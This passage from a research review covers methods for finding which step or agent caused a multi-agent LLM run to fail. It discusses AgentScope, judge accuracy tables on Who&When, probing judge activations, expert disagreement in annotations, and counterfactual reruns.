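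2. It checks for each of ten types of failure separately. To find an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, for example, it gives a language model the purpose of the previous step and the action that followed, and asks whether they match.
3. It keeps all the suspected failures, with the evidence for each.
4. A language model compares them and selects the one with the greatest effect on the outcome.

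Because the checks are separate, the language model doesn't have to find every kind of error in a long log at once, but running them takes time. On a sample of 20 runs, AgentScope took about 25 seconds for a run with 4 steps and 750 seconds for one with 120.

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. The judges did not have the correct answer to the agents' task, except possibly in the last three rows, where Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they had it.

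| Judge | Short, automatically generated runs | Long, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o with AgentScope | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with AgentScope | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 51% | 36% |

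GPT-4o is the oldest of these models, and its scores are now only of historical interest. The newer models locate the error far more often without any special method, but they still miss it in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The small differences between the newer models mean little, because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. On the long runs, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 amounts to one run.

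Judges are better at identifying the responsible agent than the responsible step. In the long runs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but found the right step only 36% of the time. Knowing the agent is less useful for repairs, because one agent may act many times in a run. Bi and colleagues add that a judge can score well by guessing the agent that acts most often.

Giving credit for near misses can also make judges look more accurate than they are. When Bi and colleagues accepted any answer within three steps of the right one, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the short runs rose from 21% to 79%. But those runs average only 9 steps, and in a 9-step run, always guessing the middle step would be counted as correct for 7 of the 9 possible answers.

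Bi and colleagues also built their own test, AgentErrata, by planting errors in 303 successful runs and confirming that the runs then failed. AgentScope found the right step in 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 1% to 18% for the simpler methods. The planted errors came from the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage. Agents in ordinary use may fail in ways outside those ten types.

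### What a judge's activations contain

When a model judging a failed run picks the wrong step, its activations may still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven small models reading failed runs. For the largest, Qwen 7B, the probe identified the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods.

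They describe this as a gap between what the models know and what they say, but the probes had an advantage in the comparison because they were trained on runs with labelled errors, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe could also learn the annotators' habits, such as which kinds of step they tend to blame.

Editing the models gives stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues found some attention heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced the written answer. They then used the step favoured by the first group to alter the output of the second, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs from 14% to 30%. The model therefore already held at least some information that could improve its answer, like the vision-language models that captured visual details without using them. However, they needed labelled runs to find the right heads,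 so the result does not show that the model could have used the information unaided.

### When experts disagree

All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each failed run has one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts, with between five and more than ten years' experience in AI, to annotate 289 failed runs independently. The experts recorded whether each step helped cause the failure and, if it did, explained why and described what the agent should have done.

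The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations. In one of their examples, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats starting with code as a mistake, while another finds it acceptable.

The figures sound worse than they are, because a step that all three experts marked represents three separate judgements. For every 100 marked steps, the experts made about

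(16 × 3) + (28 × 2) + (56 × 1) = 160 marks

and 104 of those marks, or 65%, had the support of at least one other expert. The chance that a particular colleague had marked the same step was a little under half. Against that background, a judge that finds the labelled step in 52% of runs looks less poor than it would if experts always agreed. The comparison is only rough, because Who&When asks for one step per run and these experts could mark as many as they liked.

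Some of the disagreement may arise because In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which strategies to consider correct. An expert who marks every questionable step will disagree with one who marks only serious errors, even if both understand the run the same way.

Some disagreement is also plain error. Sun and colleagues had three people judge each OSReward run, and senior reviewers settled the disputes. The reviewers later re-examined 373 difficult runs and found that 18 had the wrong verdict. The original annotators judged only whether the agent had succeeded, which should be easier than finding the step that made it fail, yet they disagreed in 25% of the runs.

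In and colleagues also found that a language model names different steps when it analyses the same run several times, and they take this as further evidence that failures have several valid explanations. But an unreliable judge would vary in the same way. Giving the experts the same runs again after a few months would be more informative. If they disagreed with their own earlier answers as often as with one another, much of the disagreement would be noise, whereas if each expert repeated their earlier answers, they would more likely be applying different standards.

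Their evaluation of AI judges also allows for several answers. They combined three attempts by each model into a ranked list of suspect steps, then scored the list on how close to the top it placed the steps that most experts had marked. On the long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. In and colleagues argue that models scored low in earlier tests because those tests insisted on one right answer, not because the models lacked ability. However, the two kinds of score are not comparable. A model can rank steps much better than chance and still often fail to find the decisive one. Researchers could test the claim by scoring the same answers both ways.

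When experts disagree about which step caused a failure, investigators who can rerun the agents can test the effect of correcting each step. Suppose nobody in the hotel-booking team notices the wrong date from step 2, and at step 8 a checking agent approves the booking without comparing it with the request. One expert blames step 2 and another blames step 8. The investigators can make each correction separately, over several reruns. If only the correction at step 2 reliably leads to the right booking, the evidence favours the first expert. If each correction does so on its own, both experts have identified a mistake that mattered. Investigators following the earliest-error convention would still select step 2, but the developers would have reason to repair the checking agent as well, since it could also catch wrong dates from other sources.
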